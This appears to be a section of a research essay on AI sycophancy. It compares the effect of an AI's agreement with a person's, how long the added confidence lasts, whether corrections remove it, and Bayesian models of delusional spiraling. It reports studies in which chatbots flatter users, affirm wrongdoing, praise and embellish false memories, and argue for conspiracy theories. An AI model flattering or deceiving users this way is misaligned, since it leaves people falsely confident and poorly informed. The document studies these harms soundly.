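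## Is an AI's agreement stronger than a person's?

People also make each other more confident in mistakes. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied this by showing people a staged crime, letting them pick out the wrong man and then telling them they were right. These experiments are the best support for the view that an AI's agreement works like a person's, because a single remark from a stranger changed how certain the witnesses said they had been.

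### A remark after a line-up

The psychologists Wells and Bradfield began this research in 1998. Their participants tried to identify a culprit from a line-up that did not include him, so every choice was wrong. The experimenter then told some of them, chosen at random, "Good, you identified the suspect". He or she told others that the suspect was a different member of the line-up, and told the rest nothing. People who heard the confirming remark recalled being more certain of their choice than those who heard nothing, and people who heard the correction recalled being less certain.

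Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, ran a version with 253 students. Each watched a one-minute video in which a man on a roof drops an object down an air shaft and runs. The experimenter told them the man had planted a bomb, showed them photographs of six other men, and urged anyone who hesitated to choose as best they could. Students who heard the confirming remark recalled being more confident in their choice. They also reported having had a better view of the man, paying closer attention and seeing more of his face, although the video had ended before they heard the remark. The effect was about the same whether they heard it immediately or 48 hours later.

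In *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (2014), Steblay, Wells and Douglass pooled results from 7,000 participants. A slide presentation, the National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, lists average effects of the confirming remark compared with no remark:

| Question to the witness | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| How certain were you that you identified the gunman? | 0.98 |
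| How willing would you be to testify in court? | 0.98 |
| How easy was it to identify the man? | 0.86 |
| How good was your view of him? | 0.58 |
| How closely were you paying attention? | 0.48 |

A *d* of 0.98 means that the average witness who heard the remark recalled being more certain than about 84% of those who heard nothing. This effect is seven times as large as that of Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant, which raised certainty by 0.14 SD on tasks with a correct answer. The remark also affects witnesses who chose correctly, but Wells and colleagues cite earlier work in which it affected those who were wrong more strongly.

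The pattern extends beyond students watching videos. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* describes 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom, who answered questions about their memory before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect.

These experiments mainly compare agreement with silence, so they show that agreement by itself can raise reported confidence. Few of the AI experiments can show this. Corrections had less effect. *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006) found smaller effects when comparing witnesses who were told they were wrong with witnesses who were told nothing, and in the rooftop experiment the correction did not reliably change students' reports. In the number game, however, contradiction moved players about twice as far as confirmation did. One possible reason for the difference is that people who have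 to choose from a line-up without the culprit are already unsure, so they have little confidence to lose.

### Reading the witness results with care

The person running a line-up seems to know who the suspect is, so "Good, you identified the suspect" is evidence even though it contains no argument. A witness who hears it has some reason to feel surer *now*. That may be why a bare remark had such a large effect here, while bare validation from a chatbot, which has no such authority on politics, had so little effect on political opinions.

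But the witnesses were mainly asked how certain they had been when they made their choice, and nothing they heard later could change that. Their mistake was partly one of memory. In the AI experiments, people mostly report how sure they are when they answer, so someone can truthfully report being 60% sure before the chat and 85% sure after it. The two kinds of effect can't be compared on the same scale, so the sevenfold difference doesn't show that a person's agreement is seven times as powerful as a chatbot's.

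Wells and Bradfield also found that the effect largely disappeared if witnesses first spent three minutes thinking privately about how confident they were, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid. They suggest that witnesses usually form no clear memory of their own confidence, so they work it out afterwards from what they've heard. Most AI experiments ask for a confidence rating before the chat, which probably gives participants a similar reference point. People who use chatbots at home don't record a rating first, so they may be worse at noticing that a chat has made them surer. This doesn't show that chats raise their confidence more than they raise the confidence of people in experiments.

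None of the witness experiments involved an AI, so they can't show whether an AI's agreement has a larger or smaller effect than a person's. An AI could raise someone's confidence more than a person would, either because each endorsement has a larger effect or because the AI endorses beliefs more often. Researchers who measure the effect of each endorsement learn little about how often an AI gives them, and vice versa.

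### The same reply from "a human" and "an AI"

Researchers can compare the strength of single endorsements by showing everyone the same text and changing only the source label. *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* (Petrova, 2026) describes another experiment in which Cheng and colleagues did this with imagined conflicts. Participants read a reply that either validated or challenged their behaviour. The researchers told half of them that a human had written it and the other half that a machine had.

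People generally trusted the reply more when they thought a human had written it, but the validating reply swayed them just as much whether it was labeled as human or AI.

Petrova says the team's three experiments included over 2,000 people in total. The earlier vignette and live-chat experiments account for 1,604 of them, which leaves at least about 400 for this one. That is enough to detect a large difference between the labels but not a moderate one. If ratings varied as much as they did in the live chats, an experiment with 400 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale. With 800 people, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 points. The validating reply shifted people by around 2 points in the earlier vignette experiment, so either label could have increased that effect by a quarter, or about 0.5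 points, and this experiment could have missed it.

The gap between trust and influence also appears in a study of sports forecasts. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked 273 people in Germany to estimate teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Olympics. For some matches, participants first saw a probability labelled as an expert's or an AI's. The researchers had made up these probabilities, setting each a little above or below a realistic figure derived from betting odds.

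At the end, 29% of participants said the expert had been the most helpful source, 17% chose the AI, and about half said neither had helped. Yet their estimates moved at least as far towards the AI's numbers as towards the expert's. They were also slightly more confident in their estimates after seeing an AI's number, by 0.1 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

The overall difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and nearly all of it came from one sport. It was 0.29 points in field hockey but close to zero in football and handball. Wunderlich and colleagues did not predict which sports would show an effect, so the hockey result may not hold up. The study is also more about advice than agreement, because participants saw the number before giving their own estimate.

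A third experiment found that a human label could be more misleading than an AI label. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 Americans judge 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as arguing that something must be right because people have always done it. Each participant saw the comments either without labels or all with the same label, which was "human", "AI" or one of two mixtures of them.

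On a five-point scale of logical accuracy, the faulty comments scored 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. The human label seems to have made people less critical, while the AI label left them about as critical as they were with no label. Sound comments scored much the same under every label.

Participants' confidence in these judgements did not differ between the labels. Since people who saw the human label accepted more bad arguments, their confidence was probably less well calibrated.

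| What carried the label | Label people trusted more or found more helpful | Label that influenced judgement more | Label that left people surer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply about a personal conflict | Human | No difference found | Not reported |
| Forecast of a match | Human expert | No significant difference | AI, by 0.1 on a six-point scale |
| News comment with faulty reasoning | Human | Human | No difference found |

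The findings may be inconsistent partly because the tasks differed. Nahar and colleagues note that in earlier research people often rated writing and news lower when AI was involved, but sometimes preferred an AI when they had a decision to make, particularly if it seemed more capable. Forecasting a match seems better suited to a computer than commenting on a news story. By that reasoning, the steak cook might give an AI's "yes" a bit more weight than a neighbour's, and the man from the Christmas story might give it a bit less. But the evidence so far gives no good reason to expect a large difference either way.

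Beliefs about a particular AI may matter more than whether people see the word "AI". In a later exchange of letters, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Cheng and colleagues add that participants in the label experiment who saw the AI as more objective were more affected by its sycophancy. This correlation may arise because perceived objectivity makes a reply more persuasive, or because people who already agree with a reply are more likely to describe its source as objective.

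### A label doesn't turn a chatbot into a friend

Label experiments give everyone the same words and change only the stated source. This makes them good tests of what people believe about a source, but they don't compare a real AI with a real person. If two groups read a validating reply from a chatbot and one group is told that a human wrote it, both groups still read a reply with a chatbot's usual length, tone and choice of arguments.

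A friend who agreed would probably give fewer reasons than a chatbot. The man who announced the pregnancy might get three paragraphs from a chatbot on why sharing happy news is natural, and "you're fine, don't worry about it" from a friend. In the political experiments, one-sided facts seemed to have a larger effect than validation. If that holds for personal conflicts, the chatbot's longer reply could have more effect because it gives people more reasons to think they were right, even if they don't care about the label.

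Other differences favour the friend. She may know the brother, may have been at the dinner, and may have disagreed with the man often enough that her agreement carries some weight. A source labelled "human" whom participants never meet is a stranger with none of these advantages, and strangers are rarely the people whose approval matters most.

People also overlook labels. In the fallacy study, only 415 of the 505 participants could later identify the label they had seen, although the result held when the researchers excluded the others. In daily use, people seldom forget that they're talking to a chatbot. Experiments could find little or no label effect partly because a line of text at the top of a page does little to make participants think about the source.

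A direct test would have people take the same question to a real AI assistant or a real human adviser, and record both the replies and how people's confidence changed. Researchers would need the replies because the AI and the human would differ in how often they agreed as well as in how persuasive they were.

### How often models and people agree

Cheng and colleagues measured how often AIs endorse users' actions by giving 3,027 requests for advice to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Of the replies that took a clear position, they calculated the share that explicitly approved of what the user had done. For comparison, answers from advice columnists and the most popular answers on Reddit approved 39% of the time.

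The published paper's best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the models as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. Given a human rate of 39%, that would put the models at about 58% (39 × 1.49). But The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the range across the 11 models as 38 to 55 percentage *points* above the human rate. An average of 49 points fits that range, so the models must have approved about 88% of the time (39 + 49), more than twice as often as people did. The 49% figure therefore makes the gap sound much smaller than it was.

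The gap applies only to replies that took a side. In the October 2025 version of the paper, the median model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 requests, or about 29%. The 88% is a fair measure of which way models lean when they give a verdict, but they usually don't give one, so the typical model explicitly approved in only roughly a quarter of all its replies. Cheng and colleagues found that the models were still more affirming than people under other definitions, including one that counted implied approval.

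The models also received 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a side. There is no human rate to compare this with, so we can't tell how much more lenient the models were than people.

### Where the 0% comes from

The starkest comparison uses 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" The models cleared the poster of blame in 51% of them, and humans did so in 0%.

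That 0% comes from how the researchers chose the posts and is not a finding about people. They selected only posts on which the forum's verdict was "You're the Asshole", then used the same verdict as the human answer, so the human score had to be 0%. If they had selected posts on which one of the models blamed the poster, that model would have scored 0%, and the forum's readers would almost certainly have scored higher.

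The figure also doesn't mean that every reader blamed the poster, since some readers were outvoted. Suppose 80% of readers blame the poster on a typical post. A randomly chosen reader would then clear the poster 20% of the time, and the fair comparison would be between 51% and 20%.

The 51% is still useful as an error rate if one accepts the readers' verdict as the standard. The models cleared about half of the posters whom the forum had blamed. They did not clear the other half, so Cheng's remark in Stanford's announcement (2026) that AI advice by default "does not tell people that they're wrong" is a little too strong.

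### Is a stranger the right comparison?

In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect of affirming replies but questions the choice of human baseline. In the part that Simanaitis quotes, Meng argues that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life, where humans are also likely to be sycophantic.

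This objection is serious because popular Reddit comments are written and upvoted by strangers who will never meet the poster, and bluntness may well help a comment get upvotes. Someone who complains to friends about their brother is more likely to get sympathy. If friends approve 80% of the time, a chatbot that approves 88% of the time is only slightly more flattering than the people its users would otherwise have asked.

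In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. Users treat the same assistant as an adviser, a neutral outsider and an editor, so no single group of humans is a perfect comparison. Cheng and colleagues chose third parties with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as external and objective. They also cite their check with paid online workers.

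But paid workers are strangers too, so their judgements can't show how friends would have replied. Cheng and colleagues concede that close relationships bring their own norms and lasting consequences, and that nobody yet knows whether friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers do. A sister might agree with her brother to keep the peace, or she might disagree because she knows he often gives away secrets.

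The best baseline for measuring the harm is whatever the AI replaces. Someone who would have posted on Reddit would have heard from strangers. In one survey that Cheng and colleagues cite, 30% of teenagers reported talking to an AI instead of a real person for serious conversations, and many of them would presumably have talked to a friend or a parent. Other users would have asked nobody, so the baseline for them is no conversation at all.

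### Equal strength, unequal frequency

Even if an AI's agreement has exactly the same effect as a person's, the choice of adviser can change how sure people end up. Suppose 100 people are each wrong about a conflict and each asks one adviser about it, and that agreement from any source raises confidence by 5 points while disagreement lowers it by 10. Only the AI's rate of agreement below comes from the conflict posts. The other two are invented, and the example counts every reply that doesn't clear the person of blame as disagreement.

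| Adviser | Agrees with | Disagrees with | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 51 people | 49 people | −2.35 points |
| Stranger | 20 people | 80 people | −7 points |
| Sympathetic friend | 70 people | 30 people | +0.5 points |

For the AI, the sum is (51 × 5 − 49 × 10) / 100 = −2.35. People who ask the AI end up 4.65 points more confident in their false belief than people who ask a stranger, even though a given reply is no more persuasive from the AI than from the stranger. A label experiment could not detect this difference, because the researchers decide how many people receive each kind of reply.

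In this example, the AI's users still end up less sure of their false beliefs than when they began. They are more sure only than people who received more corrections, so the AI's harm comes entirely from the corrections it failed to make. With these effect sizes, mistaken people's average confidence rises only if an adviser agrees with more than two thirds of them.

Comparing the AI with the friend reverses the result. People who ask the AI end up 2.85 points less sure of their error than people who ask the friend, so switching to a chatbot would be a small improvement for those who now ask the friend. Whether the AI or the friend leaves people more sure depends on how often friends agree with people who are in the wrong. Answering Meng's objection requires that rate, and no study here has measured it.

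In the example, each person also has only one conversation. A friend tires of hearing about the same quarrel, but an assistant will discuss it every night for a week, so its users may hear agreement more times even if it is no more likely than the friend to agree in any one conversation. How much this adds to their confidence depends on whether each increase lasts until the next conversation.

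## How long the added confidence lasts

The steak cook who is 85% sure after his chat may be back at 60% by dinner. In that case, the chatbot's agreement affects only what he decides that afternoon. If the extra 25 points last, he will start his next chat at 85% and may become even more confident.

Suppose someone discusses the same belief with an agreeing assistant every evening, and each chat adds 4 points to their confidence. If a share *r* of any added confidence is left by the next evening, the total gain straight after the *n*th chat is

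4 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = 4 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

| Share left by the next evening | Gain after 1 chat | Gain after 7 chats | Gain in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| 50% | 4 points | 7.9 points | 8 points |
| 90% | 4 points | 20.9 points | 40 points |

Nobody can be more than 100% sure, so later chats must eventually add less than 4 points. Still, whether the overall effect is small or serious depends mostly on *r*, which an experiment with one chat and one rating can't measure. Simulations of long conversations, such as those in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, in effect set *r* to 1, because the simulated user starts each exchange with the belief the last one produced.

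Most experiments measure confidence within minutes of the chat. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the political experiments and the number game, people gave their final ratings while they still clearly remembered the assistant's replies.

### A robbery, five false details and a week's wait

An early exception is *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for showing that leading questions can change what witnesses remember. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop. After playing Pac-Man for a few minutes, most participants answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video. Five questions contained a false detail. One question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped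 off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups. One group answered the questions in an online survey. A second typed its answers to a scripted chatbot, which moved on to the next question whatever the person typed. A third answered a chatbot running on GPT-4, which reacted to each answer and praised people who accepted the false details. The control group did not answer the questions.

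When one participant answered yes to the question about the camera and the car, the praising chatbot told them they were correct. It added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and called the participant's attention to detail commendable.

All 200 participants then rated statements about the video from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and 194 of them did so again a week later. The researchers counted a rating of 5 or higher for any of the five false details as a false memory. They subtracted 4 from the rating to score confidence in that memory from 1 to 3.

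| Group | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later | Confidence, same day | Confidence, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Praising chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

Measuring the effect of endorsement requires comparing the praising chatbot with the scripted one. Participants in both groups answered the same questions from what they believed was an AI police chatbot, but only the praising chatbot reacted to their answers. The control group encountered none of the false details during questioning, so the difference between it and the praising group also includes the effect of the leading questions. The survey group did encounter them, but on a form rather than in a conversation with a supposed police AI.

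Even this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because the praising chatbot also contradicted people who resisted a false detail. When one participant wasn't sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo (none did), the chatbot replied that this didn't match the records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. Pushing someone towards a new error in this way is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. The chatbot also invented supporting details, as it did with the camera, so its effect includes that of false evidence as well as agreement.

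### Did the gap in confidence grow?

On the first day, confidence was 0.21 points higher in the praising group than in the scripted group, but the difference was not significant. (The paper gives two *p*-values for this comparison, 0.328 and 0.192.) A week later the gap was 0.33 points and significant. Confidence did not change significantly over the week in either group, so the wider gap does not clearly show that the effect of praise grows with time. In standard deviations the two gaps are about 0.29 and 0.45, each with a margin of error of about ±0.4 because the study had so few people.

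The number of false memories showed the opposite pattern of significance. The praising group had 0.48 more than the scripted group on the first day, which was significant, and 0.42 more after a week, which wasn't. Probably neither gap changed much, and one gained significance while the other lost it by chance. If so, any effect of the praising chatbot was still present a week later, which is the more important finding.

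Another problem is that the confidence score mixes how sure people were of their false memories with how many people had one. Anyone with a false memory scores at least 1, so a group can average 0.79 only if people without false memories count as zeros. Suppose that people with false memories average 1.4 in both groups, but 80% of the praising group and 57% of the scripted group have one. The group averages would be 1.12 and 0.80, almost exactly the figures after a week, even though people with false memories were equally sure of them in both groups. Chan and colleagues have released their data, so another researcher could check this.

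### Why the control group caught up

After a week, people in the praising group had about as many false memories as before (1.84, compared with 1.82). Their lead over the control group still shrank by about a third, from 1.28 to 0.82, because the control group's false memories nearly doubled, from 0.54 to 1.02.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people in the control and survey groups began to confuse what they had seen with what they had later heard or imagined. On the first day, the control group had answered follow-up questions about whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car and whether one of the robbers had a tattoo. A week later, some may have remembered the tattoo but forgotten that it came from a questionnaire.

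Whether the effect faded depends on how it is measured. After a week, the number of false details in the testimony had not fallen, and that total is what matters to a detective interviewing the witness then. But the number of errors people would have made without the chatbot had risen, so the chatbot accounted for fewer of them.

Confidence in accurate memories fell by roughly 0.1 points in every group over the week, as expected from ordinary forgetting. Confidence in false memories didn't fall significantly in any group. The comparison is rough because the zeros affect the false memories much more, but it provides no evidence that time alone corrects the errors.

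The chatbot also endorsed these errors very soon after they formed. A person who said yes to the question about the car had usually got the idea from the question itself, a few seconds earlier. The experiment is therefore more like the line-up studies, in which people confirmed a witness's recent mistake, than the case of the cook who had held a belief about searing for twenty years.

The closest follow-up study, by mostly the same team, is *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), in which chatbots slipped misinformation into conversations with 180 people about an article they had read. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, this produced false memories and lowered confidence in accurate ones, but the study covered only immediate recall. No independent team appears to have repeated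 the one-week comparison between a scripted and a praising chatbot.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer and describe their work as the first longitudinal experimental evidence on the effects of sycophantic AI. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a group with no AI. People with an assistant had twelve conversations with it, one every other day, each lasting 7 to 20 turns. For each conversation they chose from a list of sixteen topics, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that uncritical support might do some harm.

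After each conversation, participants rated how certain they felt about their perspective. The sycophantic group was more certain than the challenging group but did not differ from the neutral group, and ratings stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. The only rating that rose was how well people felt the assistant understood them.

This counts against the idea that regular flattery makes people steadily surer of themselves in general. It provides little evidence about *r*, because participants rated their certainty at the end of each day's chat, and nobody asked them on Friday how sure they still were about Monday's dilemma. The study made the usual measurement twelve times, so a participant could have lost all of Monday's extra certainty by Tuesday without affecting the results. One more question per session, about an earlier dilemma, would have tested how long the added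 certainty lasted.

The study could also have missed a small effect. With about 340 people in each group, it had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD in average certainty between two assistants. That difference is nearly three times the largest increase that extra sycophancy produced in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The group with no AI can't be used to look for a smaller effect, because its members completed only the opening and closing surveys.

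In a shorter experiment by the same team, 391 people had a single conversation and then rated the kinds of support they had received. The sycophantic assistant scored 0.39 SD higher than the neutral one for certainty, which the researchers describe as confidence and clarity about next steps. People may credit an assistant with making things clearer without being any surer of their own view, but the result is a reason not to treat the null finding from the three-week study as conclusive.

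The longer study is limited in what it can show about false beliefs because its topics had no correct answers and the researchers reset the assistant's memory after every conversation. Many commercial assistants now remember earlier chats, and one that remembers a user's quarrel from last week can continue to support the user over it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation can make assistants more sycophantic, so the results might have been different if the assistant had kept its memory for the three weeks.

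### What persuasion studies can and can't add

Researchers have tracked the effects of persuasion for longer than those of agreement. In persuasion studies, an AI argues for a position the researchers chose, and people move towards a view they held only weakly or not at all. When an AI agrees with someone, that person already holds the view and becomes surer of it. The AI can influence people through one-sided facts in both cases, so the persuasion results are relevant, but they don't directly measure how long the confidence added by agreement lasts.

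In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults had conversations averaging about nine minutes with models that tried to persuade them on political issues. The researchers later recontacted those who had talked with GPT-4o. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a similar study of moral judgements with about fifty people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including professional fundraisers who asked people to give to Save the Children.

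| Time since the chat | Agreement with the user's own error | Persuasion towards a new view |
|---|---|---|
| One week | False memories as common as on the first day | – |
| Two weeks | Apparently untested | Shift in moral judgements at least as large as on the first day |
| One month | Apparently untested | 36–42% of the shift in political opinions left |
| About four and a half months | Apparently untested | No detectable effect on a new donation |

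The result for moral judgements is based on 45 people who returned and only just reached significance, so the political study is the better guide. Less of the AI's effect lasted in the comparison with human persuaders, where 14% remained when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, so there is no sign that people forget an AI's arguments faster than a person's.

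If the 4.04-point rise in certainty from the political experiments faded at the same rate as the British opinions, between 1.5 and 1.7 points would be left after a month. That would be hard to notice in one person, though they would start their next chat with an agreeing assistant slightly more certain than they were before the first.

Confidence gained from a chatbot's agreement may well fade at a different rate from the effects of persuasion. A persuaded person has moved away from a view that their friends, habits and newspapers probably still support, and these influences can lead them back to it. Someone whose existing view a chatbot has endorsed faces no such pressure, so the extra confidence might last longer. But it might also fade sooner, because "you're right" leaves little to remember, while a persuaded person has usually heard a new argument. In Chan and colleagues' experiment,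 the number of false memories held up for a week, which fits the idea that the effect lasts longer, but the chatbot supplied vivid invented details along with its praise.

### Whether a correction removes it

A user's confidence can fall with time, or because they later read an article, ask another chatbot or talk to someone who knows better.

The most direct test of a later correction is a study of persuasion, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them,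 and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the AI argued for the claim and fell to 10% after the correction. The average reversal was much smaller, but it occurred again with the standard version of GPT-4o, where belief rose by 11.9 points, fell by 15.4 and ended 3.2 points below where it started.

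Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than reversed the effect of the false case. But people who heard the false case before the correction finished only 5.8 points below where they began in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second, while people who heard only the case against their theory finished 12.1 and 12.9 points below.

| Experiment | Change after arguments against the theory only | Change after arguments for it, then a correction | Difference |
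|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 points | −5.8 points | 6.3 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 points | −3.2 points | 9.7 points |

Some of the misleading chat's effect may therefore have lasted after the correction. The difference could also arise because a correction that rebuts particular claims is weaker than a full conversation against the theory. A fair test would give everyone the same correction but only some people the misleading chat beforehand.

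Older research makes it plausible that some of the added confidence survives a correction. A false claim can keep shaping people's reasoning after it has been retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky in which corrections reduced the influence of misinformation but did not fully erase it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) adds that people need another explanation to replace the false one. The cook has noticed that seared steaks taste better, and he thinks sealed-in juices are the reason. A correction that only denies the sealing leaves the better taste unexplained, so one that also attributes the flavour to the browned surface is more likely to last.

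The corrections in the conspiracy experiments also had advantages over those an ordinary user would get. They came right after the misleading chat, from researchers who told participants that the AI had deceived them. The cook is more likely to come across a correction weeks later, in a magazine that doesn't mention his chatbot. The participants had also started out unsure, and Costello and colleagues leave it to future work to test what happens when an AI entrenches the views of people who already believe a conspiracy theory.

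An agreeable assistant may also mislead a user without saying anything false, which makes the false belief harder to correct. In the conspiracy experiments, the correction worked by rebutting untrue claims. But even in the conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, arguing for the theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The AI had chosen true facts that suggested a false conclusion, much as the confirming chatbot did in the number game. A fact-checker would find little to rebut in such a conversation, so a correction would have to supply the facts that the assistant left out.

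Corrections wear off too. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) studied misconceptions that people had picked up without AI. A conversation with an AI tutor at first corrected them better than a textbook did, but two months later much of that advantage had gone. Both groups still did better than people who had received no correction. Challenging an opinion can even strengthen it. Some participants in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* reported being more committed to their position after a chatbot had argued from values they didn't share.

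All of this assumes that the user hears a correction. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' single-conversation studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an assistant and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant felt 0.26 SD more strongly than those who had used the neutral one that they had already talked the problem through enough. In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic assistant were also relatively more inclined to take personal problems to the AI. They spent no less time with other people, so a friend could still have corrected them if the subject came up.

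## Do users discount agreement that does not depend on the truth?

The chatbot has told the steak cook that searing seals in the juices. The less often it would have agreed with him if he were wrong, the more confident its agreement should make him. Its agreement would settle the question if it agreed only with people who are right, but is no evidence about steak if it agrees with everyone.

### What a "yes" is worth

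The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Someone who is 60% sure has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. Bayes' rule then becomes

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is how often the assistant agrees with users who are right, divided by how often it agrees with users who are wrong.

Suppose an assistant agrees with 95% of users who are right and 60% of users who are wrong. If a user is 60% confident before asking, the odds that they are right are 1.5. The assistant's agreement raises those odds to 1.5 × 95/60 = 2.375, which is a probability of 2.375/3.375, or about 70%. The user should become more confident, but only by about ten percentage points.

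If the user instead thinks the assistant agrees with only 10% of people who are wrong, the ratio becomes 9.5, the new odds are 14.25, and belief rises to about 93%. The reply is the same in both cases, so the extra 23 points come entirely from the user underestimating how often the assistant agrees with people who are wrong.

Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose 100 users are each 60% sure, and 60 of them are right. The assistant agrees with 57 of the 60 who are right and 24 of the 40 who are wrong. It therefore agrees with 81 users, of whom 57 (70%) are right. If all 81 become 93% sure, they are overconfident by 23 percentage points on average.

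A "no" from this assistant is much stronger evidence than a "yes". It disagrees with 5% of users who are right and 40% of users who are wrong, a ratio of 1/8, so someone who was 60% sure should drop to about 16% after a "no". People similarly give more weight to criticism than to praise from a friend who is usually kind.

In practice, users don't know these rates. They see only their own conversations, and they seldom find out afterwards who was right.

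### A simulated conversation

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and colleagues worked out what happens when the exchange is repeated. (Batista and Griffiths' derivation covered a single reply.) Their simulated user wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, and the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to belief, as in Batista and Griffiths' model.
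2. The assistant looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The assistant mentions one. An impartial reply reports either fact at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the assistant has to invent it.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

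The assistant's rate of sycophancy is the share of its replies that are sycophantic. The "naive" user doesn't know that any replies are sycophantic and treats every claim as a true fact picked at random. Each claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so one claim that vaccines are dangerous raises the user's confidence that they are from 50% to 60%. After hearing twelve more claims for the falsehood than for the truth, the user is over 99% sure of the falsehood, the level that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic.

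An impartial assistant rarely produces such a run, because the facts tend to support the truth. But when a user of a sycophantic assistant reaches 60% confidence in the false belief by chance, the user voices it more often and the assistant supports it more often, which makes the user likelier to voice it again. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an assistant that made random false claims regardless of the user's opinion. At every rate, it misled fewer naive users than the sycophantic assistant did, so the feedback adds to the harm done by the false claims.

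The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the naive users became 99% sure of the falsehood. The paper graphs the results for the other rates. The figures below are calculated from the model's rules for a conversation with no limit on the number of rounds, so they should be somewhat higher than the simulated results.

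| Sycophantic replies | Naive users misled if the assistant can invent claims | Naive users misled if it makes only true claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 13% | 3% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

In the last column, the assistant can only choose the more pleasing of its two facts. When the user voices the false belief, both facts point to the truth 36% of the time, so the assistant has to report evidence against it. This slows the spiral but doesn't prevent it.

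### If the user knows

Chandra and colleagues then simulated an "informed" user, who knows how a sycophantic assistant picks its claims but not how often the assistant is sycophantic. This user first treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then learns from the replies.

Far fewer informed users were misled. When the assistant could invent claims and between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic, the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial assistant. The rate fell once the share of sycophantic replies reached 60%, because such constant agreement made the sycophancy obvious. An assistant limited to true claims misled more informed users than one that could invent claims, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

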